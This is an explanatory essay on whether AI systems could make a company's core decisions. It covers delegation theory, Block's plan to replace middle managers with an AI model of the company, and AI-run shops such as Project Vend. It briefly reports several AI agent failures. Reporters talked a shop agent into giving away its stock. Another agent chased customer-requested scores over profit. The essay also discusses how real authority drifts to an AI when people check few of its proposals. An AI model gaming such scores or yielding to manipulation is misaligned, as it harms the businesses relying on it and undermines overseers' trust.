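# Could an AI System Make Most of a Company's Core Decisions, and What Would Happen to Management Hierarchies?

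## What core decisions are, and what managers are for

Most companies of any size run on a hierarchy. Front-line staff report to managers, who report to other managers, up to a chief executive who answers to a board. Some companies have tried to do without it. The online retailer Zappos eliminated all its managers in 2014, according to a Fortune (2023) article on flat organisations. The article also quotes the Harvard scholars Michael Lee and Amy Edmondson, who say the managerial hierarchy is "as persistent as are calls for its replacement".

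In the latest proposals to cut management, some companies would put an AI system at the centre of the firm to allocate resources, set priorities and write the product roadmap, and would remove most middle managers. Debate about these plans tends to conflate whether an AI system can decide well, whether a company that relies on one needs fewer managers, and whether the law allows it to decide. Even if the system chose markets well, the company might still lack people to calm an angry customer or sign the accounts.

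### Core decisions

A core decision determines where a company's money and people go, what the company will compete on, or what it will build next. For example, the leaders of a software firm that sells an accounting program and a payroll program decide each year how to split the development budget between the two. They also choose whether to enter a new market, such as Brazil, and set the roadmap, which lists the features engineers will build and in what order. Approving a refund or filling Tuesday's shift is not a core decision, though a company makes thousands of such routine decisions for every roadmap.

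These decisions differ in ways that matter when a firm is considering handing them to software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes tasks by features that include criticality (how much harm a failure does), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility. The budget split is fairly reversible, since the firm can move money next quarter, though rehiring a team it has let go is harder. Entering Brazil commits the firm to licences, staff and customers, and leaving costs money. The roadmap is easy to reorder on paper but probably the hardest of the three to check, because nobody sees how the features that weren't chosen would have sold.

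In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decision-making into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which to carry out), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and rewarding people for it). They argued that organisations whose managers own little of the business survive by giving initiation and implementation to some people and ratification and monitoring to others, because people who spend other people's money need a check. In a small firm whose owner knows everything relevant, the owner can safely do all four, since the owner bears the losses from any mistake.

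An AI system owns no shares and loses nothing when the company has a bad year. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, it is like a salaried manager, so it may draft the roadmap but someone else should ratify it. The comparison is loose because Fama and Jensen had in mind managers with interests of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps) arguably have no hidden agenda, and they worry more about objectives that designers specified badly. Having someone else ratify decisions helps with either problem.

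### Four degrees of delegation

Companies can hand over a decision by degrees. Engineers have thought about automation this way for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely as the degree of automation changes. For a company, four degrees are enough to describe how much of a decision has been handed over.

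| Degree | What the AI system does | What a person does | Example: entering Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Supplies analysis | Frames the options and chooses | The system forecasts demand and the chief executive weighs the forecast with other evidence |
| Proposes for approval | Picks an option | Approves or refuses before anything happens | The system recommends Brazil and waits for a signature |
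| Decides subject to veto | Picks an option and starts on it | May stop it afterwards | The system starts recruiting in São Paulo and the chief executive can call a halt |
| Decides alone | Picks an option and carries it out | Sets limits beforehand, reads the results | The system enters Brazil within a budget that the board fixed |

Published scales for AI agents have more levels but run in the same direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It argues that the level is a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that even at the mildest degree, where the AI only advises,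 flawed advice can worsen the human decision that follows. A company that knows a model is good at ordering roadmaps therefore still has to decide how much say the model should have over them.

A veto is weaker than a power of approval. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can stop the work only at a cost. Suppose a company has entered Brazil, and pulling out after three months would cost $2 million. If the chief executive then learns that Mexico would have earned $1 million more, she will stay in Brazil. If she had known this when asked to approve the proposal, she would have chosen Mexico.

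Delegation can also be a matter of degree. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026), the organisation carries out a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and that of a reference process it has already validated. If the system would split the $10 million budget 8 to 2 and the finance team's usual method would split it evenly, equal weights give a split of 6.5 to 3.5. Averaging works well for budgets but poorly for market entry, and the average of two roadmaps may be a sequence that nobody would defend.

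### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide under law, contract or company rules. Real authority is effective control over the company's decisions, whoever holds that right. Aghion and Tirole start from the familiar observation that shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

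Their model has a boss, a subordinate and several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one project is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. With probability E the boss learns what every project would pay; with probability e the subordinate does. Both can raise their odds by working harder, and the work is costly. An informed boss picks her own favourite. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because his choice is worth something to her on average and a guess is not. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. The subordinate's real authority is therefore

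(1 − E) × e

and the boss holds formal authority the whole time.

If the subordinate is an AI system that always has a proposal ready, e = 1, and if the boss independently examines 10% of its proposals, E = 0.1. The system then holds real authority over the other 90%, although the boss signs everything. A human subordinate who had researched a proposal only half the time would hold 45%. The examination has to be independent because the informed boss in the model knows the payoffs of all the alternatives, and a manager doesn't learn those by reading the system's summary of its own proposal.

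This costs the company less when the proposals are closer to what she would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole use α for the fraction of her best profit that she can expect from the subordinate's preferred proposal. If α is 0.8, the boss who checks a tenth of proposals expects 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82% of the best profit, ignoring her own effort. If α is 0.5, she expects 55%.

She would learn little about which case she is in from how often she overrules the system. In a simple version of the model, α is also the chance that both parties favour the same project, so at α = 0.8 she overturns 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of proposals. An outsider who saw a 2% override rate could not tell whether the system was excellent or the boss had barely looked. Aghion and Tirole add that such counts need correcting for self-censorship, since subordinates hold back projects they expect to be overturned.

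In the original theory, a boss who checks less often gives up some control, but the subordinate works harder at finding good projects because they expect their proposals to be accepted. An AI system that always has a proposal ready needs no such encouragement, so a boss who checks it less often loses control without gaining any initiative.

Some of the real authority may also end up outside the firm. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off, and that the vendor has already shaped which recommendations the system will make. Park gave 20 two-option scenarios to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and tested Llama both before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After that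 training, Llama was much less able to switch its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and the leading commercial models were at least comparably rigid. The training also shifted which stakeholders the model put first in a ranking exercise. So a firm that asks for a budget split may receive the vendor's view of customers and shareholders along with the forecast. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study measures bias in the advice, not its effect on a real company. It also doesn't cover firms that align their own models.

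### Four jobs of a hierarchy

Managers do more than make decisions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues that a hierarchy is more than a wage ladder and can also allocate information, decision rights and responsibility. It adds that AI's effect on authority depends on who can evaluate outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility. Four of managers' jobs are worth distinguishing.

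- Carrying information: managers report upwards what is happening in the Brazilian office and explain downwards what the leadership wants. Block, a payments company, claims that routing information is the reason hierarchy exists.
- Handling exceptions: staff deal with ordinary cases and pass the odd ones up, a mechanism that the economist Luis Garicano turned into a model of the firm.
- Supervising and motivating people, which includes noticing who is struggling and giving good staff a reason to stay.
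- Settling conflicts, with someone answerable for the result.

When Google had several hundred employees, it abolished the managers in its engineering organisation and had every software engineer report to one executive, Wayne Rosing. The founders saw no need for managers to pass on information, because anyone who wanted to know how a project was going could ask the engineer. But managers also handle exceptions and settle disputes, and that work moved to a founder. According to *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (Garvin, 2013), too many people went straight to Larry Page, one of the founders, with questions about expense reports and interpersonal conflicts.

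Accounts of the episode differ. Garvin dates it to 2002 and says it lasted a few months. *Why manage?*, an extract from the book *Trillion Dollar Coach* published in Outlook Business, says it ran from July 2001 until near the end of 2002. In the extract, the executive coach Bill Campbell asks an engineer whether he wants a manager. The engineer says yes: "I want someone I can learn from, and someone to break ties." This evidence comes from one young company and from people who had come to favor management, so we can't conclude much from it about firms in general. But it is a clear case of a company that kept information flowing without managers and still missed them.

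Google later took a closer look at managers' role in motivating people. Its analysts set out to prove that managers do not matter, and failed. Garvin reports that in 2008 teams under high-scoring managers lost fewer people, and that retention was more strongly correlated with the manager's quality than with seniority, performance, tenure or promotions. These are correlations, and contented teams may simply give their managers higher ratings. Still, one engineering manager, Eric Clayberg, said he spent a third to half of his time looking for ways to help his team members grow, so software that replaced managers like him would have to take over a lot of this work.

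Suppose an AI system gave everyone at the accounting-and-payroll firm a perfect, current picture of the business. The two product heads would see the same figures, but each would still want the larger share of the $10 million. A Brazilian customer would still ask for a contract term that no rule covers. An engineer whose feature had dropped to the bottom of the roadmap would still wonder whether to leave. The firm could also let the system break the tie over the budget, but an identifiable person or body would still have to be accountable for the decision, which means explaining it, correcting it and bearing its consequences. The system could not bear them because it has no job or bonus to lose.

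Software that does one job well can make another harder. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI system investigates projects in place of the boss, while a human employee also investigates. The more often the system finds the answer, the less reason the employee has to look, and he may "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version, the employee's interests match the company's and the system has the final say. A system that finds the best project half the time supplies half of the possible profit. The employee, now trying half as hard, succeeds in only half of the remaining cases, so the company earns 75% of what it would have earned with no system. A perfect system would restore the whole amount. The size of the loss depends on how sharply effort responds, which is assumed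 rather than measured, but the result is a reason to think that a middling AI system increases the need for supervision.

### The arithmetic of layers

How many managers a company employs for these jobs depends on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. A table in the textbook *Organizational Behavior*, available on O'Reilly's learning platform, compares spans of 4 and 8 for a company with 4,096 front-line workers. The row for a span of 16 extends the textbook's calculation.

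| Span of control | Managers in each layer, from the bottom up | Total managers | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 + 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 | 1,365 | 6 |
| 8 | 512 + 64 + 8 + 1 | 585 | 4 |
| 16 | 256 + 16 + 1 | 273 | 3 |

The top layer is the chief executive. If every manager has exactly s direct reports, a company with N workers has (N − 1) / (s − 1) managers in total. With 4,096 workers, going from a span of 8 to a span of 16 removes 312 managers, more than half of them, but only one layer. Most of the reduction is among first-line managers, who fall from 512 to 256. A company that kept all 512 and cut only the 72 managers between them and the chief executive would have 12% fewer managers and leave the chief executive with 512 direct reports.

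Actual spans of control vary, even within one company. In 2013, some Google engineering managers had 30 direct reports, which one of the company's engineers said was deliberate, to prevent micromanaging. But Google's average span would be about six, based on Garvin's totals of 5,000 managers, 1,000 directors and 100 vice presidents for more than 37,000 employees, if those groups include everyone who managed anybody.

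Wider spans also leave managers less time for each subordinate. A manager with 24 hours a week for her reports can give eight people three hours each, but sixteen people only ninety minutes each. If her checking time stays fixed, a boss who examined 10% of what eight subordinates proposed can examine only 5% of what sixteen propose, and the real authority of subordinates who always have a proposal ready rises from 90% to 95%. Aghion and Tirole list wide spans and urgency among the main causes of this shift. When each of the sixteen also directs several AI agents, the manager has more to watch than the organization chart shows. Tomašev and colleagues treat how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue as an open question.

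## Block's plan to replace middle management with an AI model of the company

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, wants managers to have far more than sixteen direct reports. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said in Sequoia's podcast episode *Jack Dorsey* that in the ideal case the company would have no management layers and all 6,000 employees would report to him. He admitted that this sounds somewhat ridiculous by the old structure's standards, but he thinks it becomes much more manageable once most of the work goes through an AI system that anyone in the company can query.

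In February 2026 Block laid off about 4,000 people, or 40% of its staff. Other companies, including Amazon and Meta, have cut some of their managers (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*), but Jack Dorsey wants AI to take over the managers' work. He and Roelof Botha set out the plan on 31 March in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Botha is a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested early in Block, and he joined Block's board in 2011. He is its lead independent director, a post that exists because Dorsey is both chief executive and chair (Block, 2026, *Proxy Statement*).

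Fama and Jensen would have counted Botha among the people who ratify and monitor, but he helped write this proposal. A director who has co-written a plan may be slow to find fault with it. Botha says the board met several times in the three weeks before the layoffs and that the plan changed in response to directors' comments. The board also urged shareholders to vote against a proposal for a board-level technology committee.

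Block made the layoffs before the new system was ready. Dorsey told Sequoia that in December 2025 AI coding tools became good enough to work on large, old codebases like Block's, and that after the holidays none of his executives would have built the company at its existing size. They then estimated the smallest staff that could keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet the company's growth commitments while rebuilding the company around AI. They added a buffer in case of mistakes, and Dorsey says they did make some. The size of the cut was therefore based on executives' judgment of what coding tools could do, and is not evidence that an AI model of the company can replace managers.

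### The four parts

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups formed a century, six centuries a cohort and ten cohorts a legion. They infer that a leader can manage three to eight people, although two of the four spans in their example are ten. They argue that a large organisation therefore needs layers of management, and that each layer slows the flow of information. Armies, railroads and corporations accepted this, they say, because only people could carry the information, and AI removes that constraint.

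Instead of product teams working through a fixed roadmap, Block would build four things:

- Capabilities, such as payments, lending, card issuing and payroll. They have no screens of their own, but they have targets for reliability, compliance and performance.
- World models. The company world model is a continuously updated AI picture of Block's own work, resources and priorities. The customer world model does the same for each shopper and merchant, using their transactions.
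- An intelligence layer, which combines capabilities into an offer for a particular customer at a particular moment.
- Interfaces, such as Square and Cash App, where the customer sees the offer.

The company world model draws on the messages, code, documents and recorded meetings that staff produce as they work. Block's employees work remotely, so they produce many of these records. Since July, AI agents have added to them through Buzz, a platform where agents work alongside employees and that logs each agent's actions under that agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026).

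Block already uses some of this system. Dorsey reported to shareholders in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) that in early April an internal tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes to Block's live software almost by itself, with a person making only the final decision to release them. But he told Sequoia that world models able to predict what the company and its customers will do are still "a research bet".

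### From a restaurant's takings to the roadmap

The essay's main example is a restaurant that takes card payments through Square. The customer world model has a record of its sales. The restaurant's cash flow starts to tighten ahead of a seasonal dip, a pattern that has appeared in the model's data before. The intelligence layer uses the lending capability to put together a short-term loan and the payments capability to fit the repayments to the restaurant's income. It shows the owner the offer before she has thought of looking for finance.

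No product manager decided to build this loan, although people settled some things beforehand. The specialists who run the lending capability have compliance targets to meet, and the owner can decline the loan. On the scale of four degrees, the system decides alone within limits. One loan is a routine decision, but "seasonal loans for restaurants" is a product, and in an ordinary company somebody would have to choose to offer it. Under this plan, many small offers add up to that product, so no person makes the core decision to offer it.

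A forecast is enough to time the loan offer. To determine whether the loan helps the restaurant, the system would also need to estimate how the restaurant would have done without it, and Dorsey and Botha describe causal models of that kind as a future development.

Suppose the restaurant's real problem is an ageing freezer. Insurance on the freezer would help, but Block doesn't sell insurance. The intelligence layer looks for the capability, finds none and records the failure. If the same failure occurs with 5,000 restaurants, insurance moves up the list of things to build. This is what Dorsey and Botha mean when they write that "customer reality generates the backlog directly". They think the usual roadmap, in which product managers guess what to build, limits any company more than anything else.

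Using customers' failed requests to decide what to build should work well for finding the next product for existing customers, and much less well for finding a business that has no customers yet. Dorsey's account of Cash App illustrates the weakness. Square's customers were merchants, and none of their unmet requests would have pointed towards an app for sending money to friends. Block's chief operating officer at the time, who had been on PayPal's founding team, thought that problem was already solved. Dorsey told Sequoia that everyone in the company hated the eight-person project for two or three years and that he lost credibility by defending it. Cash App now brings in almost two-thirds of Block's gross profit. The board at first refused lending to merchants too, but sellers plainly wanted capital, and a log of their failed requests might have helped persuade the board sooner.

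A count of failures also doesn't measure how much time and money each one would take to fix. Insurance may need a licence in every state, while a missing inventory feature may take an afternoon to build, so 5,000 requests for one aren't directly comparable to 5,000 for the other. Dorsey accepts this, and says people must judge whether a request fits what Block wants to be or whether the customer should go elsewhere.

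### Three roles and the arithmetic of depth

The plan leaves three kinds of job. Individual contributors build and operate the four parts, and the world model gives them the context that a manager used to supply. Directly responsible individuals own a problem that cuts across teams, such as merchants in one segment leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days, with full authority to pull people from the teams they need. Player-coaches develop the people around them while still writing code or designing interfaces. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the crypto exchange Coinbase had also replaced managers with player-coaches while cutting 14% of its staff.

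Dorsey measures progress by depth. At the time of the podcast, at most about five people stood between him and any employee, and he wanted to reduce that to two or three by the end of the year. The table gives the span, or number of direct reports, that each depth would require if 6,000 people worked below him and everyone with reports had the same number.

| People between Dorsey and the front line | Reports per manager | Managers, including Dorsey |
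|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 | about 1,470 |
| 3 | about 8.5 | about 700 |
| 2 | about 18 | about 340 |
| 0 | 6,000 | 1 |

Real organisation charts are uneven and five layers is a maximum, so the first row probably overstates how many managers Block had. Going from three layers to two is the hard step, because it halves the number of managers and doubles the number of reports for each one who remains. The manager in the earlier example had 24 hours a week for her reports. If a player-coach spends half of that time writing code, each of eighteen reports gets forty minutes a week.

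Dorsey wants to make coaching an assignment instead of a reporting line, and he says a coach need not also be a strategist. This lightens the coach's job, but someone still has to set pay, decide promotions and dismiss people who do bad work, and Dorsey and Botha don't assign those tasks to any of the three roles.

### Which decisions pass to the AI

The podcast's host, Brian Halligan, proposed the name "Dorsey mode" for a company in which the AI makes most of the decisions, but Botha and Dorsey both rejected that description. Botha said the AI helps to communicate and align, while management sets the objective, perhaps some mixture of growth, gross profit per employee and customer satisfaction. Dorsey said that ideally customers make most of the decisions through what they ask the system to do. Together, these remarks and the essay give the following division.

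| Decision | Who takes it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Which offer a customer sees | Intelligence layer | Decides alone, within the limits of the capabilities |
| Who needs to know what, so that teams stay aligned | Company world model | Decides alone |
| What goes on the backlog | People, from a list that failed compositions generate | Proposes for approval |
| Whether to release code that Builderbot wrote | An employee | Proposes for approval |
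| Strategy and priorities | Directly responsible individuals | Advises |
| Ethical, novel or existential questions | People | Advises at most |
| What the company should optimise | Management | Nothing specified |

Under Block's plan, humans still decide on money, people and competitive direction, and the AI system produces only a draft of the backlog. So, at least formally, Block is not proposing to let the system make most of its core decisions.

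Real authority could still shift to the system more than the table suggests. A directly responsible individual with 90 days to stop merchants leaving will learn what is going on mostly by asking the company world model, and she has no line manager to offer a different account. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her chance of learning the alternatives independently is low, so she will usually approve what the system proposes. Dorsey described Block as "model agnostic" on the second-quarter earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), meaning it can switch between suppliers' models. If Park is right that a vendor's training affects which stakeholders a model prioritizes, a switch made to save money could unintentionally reorder the backlog.

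Another difficulty is telling exceptional cases from ordinary ones. In a hierarchy, a clerk who meets an unusual case passes it to a superior. Under Block's plan, people handle novel and ethical cases, but the intelligence layer composes offers without asking anyone, so either it must recognise an unusual case itself or an employee must happen to notice one. A restaurant owner who borrows every month to cover gambling losses might look like a reliable seasonal customer in the transaction data. Such a loan also raises the question of who would be accountable for it.

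It is also unclear who would settle disputes. Two directly responsible individuals may both want the lending team in the same quarter, and each has full authority to take it. Botha's objective function settles the matter only if someone has fixed the weights, because growth and profit per employee can favour different projects. Dorsey would probably decide, just as disputes went to Larry Page when Google abolished its engineering managers. Dorsey told Sequoia that his main regret in running Block was delegating too much, to separate chief executives for Square and Cash App, and that he had corrected this too slowly. A flatter Block would move many decisions towards him as well as towards the front line.

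### Why flat companies went back to managers

Dorsey and Botha argue that Valve, Zappos and Spotify all tried to loosen the hierarchy, and that large organisations keep returning to it because nothing else has been powerful enough to route information. The rest of their argument depends on this explanation, because a better information system would not make the next flat company succeed if earlier ones failed for other reasons.

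The video game company Valve gives them some support. Its 2012 handbook for new employees described a company without managers and listed what Valve was bad at, including spreading information internally, mentoring people and helping newcomers find their way. A world model would do the first of these better than the other two. Valve has also stayed at a few hundred employees, and it is hard to tell whether its structure could not support a larger company or its owner never wanted one.

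Zappos is weaker evidence than the essay implies. In 2015 its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, offered severance pay to anyone who did not want to work without managers, and about 14% of the staff took it. That is a large share, but paying people to leave increases departures however well information flows within a company.

Spotify always had managers. Henrik Kniberg and Anders Ivarsson described its structure in *Scaling Agile @ Spotify* (2012). Specialists in each field belonged to a chapter, and the chapter lead was their line manager, responsible for their development and salaries, while also doing day-to-day work in a team. That is close to the player-coach, one of Block's three roles. If Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew, as the essay claims, that counts against the player-coach role.

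Dorsey and Botha mention Haier, the Chinese appliance maker, as a real attempt that lacked the technology to coordinate. But in *The End of Bureaucracy* (2018), Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini described a company with tens of thousands of employees and more than 4,000 small enterprises inside it, most with ten to fifteen people. These enterprises buy services from one another and can use outside suppliers if they dislike the terms. Haier thus coordinates a large workforce with few middle managers through contracts and prices. An AI model of the whole company may work better, but large firms already had at least one way to do this.

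Halligan gave an example from HubSpot, the software company he founded. About four years after starting it, he abolished titles and organisation charts. People hated the change, and he gave up after nine months. He thinks he lacked an intelligent system with the right signals. But the complaint he remembers is that staff did not like the idea, and it is not clear that such a system would have changed their minds.

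### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The plan also assumes that the record contains what a decision-maker needs. Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against this assumption in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which criticized central economic planning. He argued that much of the knowledge that matters concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a half-idle machine, a customer about to change her mind, or a supplier who can be persuaded. The people who have this knowledge often cannot put it into a form that a central office could use, and by the time they did, it would be out of date. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

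Language models weaken part of this objection. Hayek was thinking of statistics, which leave out the particulars, but a language model can process a salesperson's messages complaining about a supplier. If someone mentions the idle machine in a chat, the company world model can include that within minutes. It still misses what nobody types, such as why a team stopped believing in its deadline. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge this limit, listing intuition, trust and "the feeling in a room" among the things their model cannot perceive, and they put people at the edge for this reason.

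The second half of Hayek's argument favours Block's plan. The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it in compressed form. A tin user, for example, needs to know that tin has become more expensive, but not why. Few things inside a company have a price, so an engineer has little idea whether her work matters more than her neighbour's. She might be able to learn this from the company world model. Botha himself makes the comparison with markets, citing Adam Smith. But prices come from people who give up money when they bid, and people can write entries in the company world model without giving up anything. Hayek's argument nearly supports the plan as long as the model only informs people who then decide for themselves. His objection has force where the system ranks the backlog, because the system is then acting like a central planner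 with only some of the relevant facts.

### Honest payments and flattering reports

Block responds to doubts about data by calling money "the most honest signal in the world". The essay argues that people lie on surveys, but a payment is a fact. This is a good reason to prefer transactions to surveys when deciding what merchants want. It doesn't apply to the company world model, because employees' work produces updates, comments and plans rather than payments, and employees have an interest in how these read.

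Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988) that employees hold information decision-makers need, and spend time trying to sway decisions that affect them by selecting or shading what they report. The company loses that working time and may also make a worse decision. Employees gain more from these efforts when the decision-maker responds more readily to what they tell her, so it can make sense for a firm to limit access to her or settle some matters by fixed rules.

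A world model that reads everything and is always available would be about as responsive to what teams tell it as any system could be. If a persuasive weekly summary wins a team one more engineer, every team will learn to write persuasive summaries. Once they all do, engineers will be assigned roughly as they would have been anyway, but each team will lose an afternoon a week to writing the summaries.

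Botha expects the reverse. He told Sequoia that companies suffer from people jockeying for position, and that a system of "ground truth" would stop products winning approval because someone argued for them more forcefully. He has a point where the record consists of things that are hard to fake. Dorsey says colleagues now bring working prototypes to meetings instead of slides, and a prototype is harder to bluff with. Software incidents and release dates are also hard to misrepresent. When Block allocates people, it could rely on records like these and give little weight to what teams write about themselves.

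People can game even hard numbers once they have a stake in them. Dorsey reported in Block's letter that live code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. An engineer whose budget depended on that figure could split one change into two to raise it. Block can check the figure against the rate of incidents after a change, which was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, but Dorsey credits that drop to a broader push on reliability as well as to AI.

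Payments are also limited as evidence. A transaction shows that money moved, but the reason has to be inferred. The restaurant's takings might have dropped because the owner put half of her sales through a rival's terminal, in which case the loan would address a problem she does not have. Some customers also deliberately disguise their payments, which is why controls against money laundering exist. In November 2026 Block agreed to pay $764 million to settle a US Justice Department investigation into its controls, according to AiSeek's *Block agrees to $764 million settlement in DOJ money-laundering investigation* (2026), although the agreement was not yet final. The investigation concerned Block's compliance, not its AI.

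### Results since the layoffs

Block's finances have improved since February. Its adjusted operating income for the third quarter was $923 million, up from $480 million a year earlier, according to Reuters (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Block went from a net loss of $309 million in the first quarter to a net profit of about $566 million in the third (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Block Inc. Q3 Profit Rises*).

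Block expects February's job cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which would account for about half of the $443 million rise in adjusted operating income. Any company that cuts 40% of its staff without losing customers saves money, whether or not an AI system takes over coordination.

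Growth accounted for the rest, mostly at Cash App, whose gross profit rose 27%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the strength almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with consumer loans up 40% to $19 billion. The main loan product, Borrow, was already growing quickly in the second half of 2025, before the layoffs. Losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables grew faster than lending, rising 65.6% to $602 million. That total includes losses on ordinary payments, so it is not a default rate, and Block's finance chief told Shaju and Srivastava that Borrow's repayment rates were strong. The profits and losses are weak evidence about the intelligence layer, because people designed and launched Borrow before Dorsey and Botha wrote their essay.

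The engineering figures bear more directly on the plan, but the layoffs distort them. If three of five engineers make ten changes a month each and the other two make two each, the average is 6.8. When those two leave, the average rises to ten, although nobody is working faster. This effect is unlikely to explain all of a 2.5-fold rise, and better tools probably explain a good part of it. Spending on product development fell 11% in the third quarter, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a much smaller drop than in headcount. The article takes lower spending and higher profit as a sign that AI is doing the work of departed staff. That is possible, but the effect would be hard to separate from the growth in lending.

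On the second-quarter call, an analyst asked Dorsey for proof that the reorganisation was on track. He said it definitely was, and that the biggest proof was how fast Block ships products, especially Buzz, which came from a very small team. His answer included no figures on management layers, the number of managers or the quality of decisions. In his prepared remarks he said that AI makes software easier to build and that "what's harder is knowing what to build". The failed compositions are supposed to solve that problem.

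Block now has a commercial interest in showing that its internal tools worked at Block, because it has begun selling them to other companies through a platform called Builderlab. Its chief operating officer expects the first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

The company has also gone back on one of its promises. Dorsey defended the size of the February cut by arguing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust. But on 4 November, a day after reporting strong third-quarter results, Block told more employees in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content that it was cutting their jobs, according to Baller Alert, which cites a notice seen by Business Insider. Block has not disclosed how many. In the notice, Block mentioned better tools for routine tasks, without naming AI, and "shifting some reporting lines", which shows that it still had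 reporting lines seven months after the essay.

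## Shops and a café run by AI agents

Block's plan leaves money, hiring and strategy to people. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with about ten staff, has given AI agents more control than that, but in much smaller businesses: an office snack shop, a boutique and a café, all with real customers and cash. In the boutique and the café, the agent also hired the staff and manages them. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, gives its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", but people are still in the loop in all three businesses.

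| Business | Model | Starting money | What people did | Money result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A small cash balance | Restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Continued from phase one | The same, and checked every purchase | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (from April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch | $100,000 | Staffed the shop, helped when Luna asked, prompted and carried out a dismissal | $61,186 left after five months |
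| Andon Café, Stockholm (from April 2026) | Google's Gemini | Just over $21,000 | Made and served the food and coffee | Still no profit in November |

### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the snack shop with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff refilled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

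Claudius lost money, mostly by being too obliging. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and models could probably fix many of the failures.

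Andon Labs had the same trouble with its other vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold customers credits at its Happy Hour price, in effect borrowing from them at a terrible interest rate. After a customer asked it to include a trust score and a business score in every message, it seemed to work harder at raising those scores than at making money.

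Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which went better than the first. Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could also check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to make payments, so that a person would check each purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

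Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either to a customer who asked for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists provide a kind of institutional memory. Large companies also use written procedures so that managers don't have to supervise every clerk, and the agent benefited from them for much the same reason.

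It is hard to know how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions together and kept adjusting them. Customer behavior also changed. Anthropic's staff had spent months pressing Claudius for deals, and by the second phase they had begun to tire of it. New customers pushed Claudius harder. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

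### An AI boss with the same blind spots

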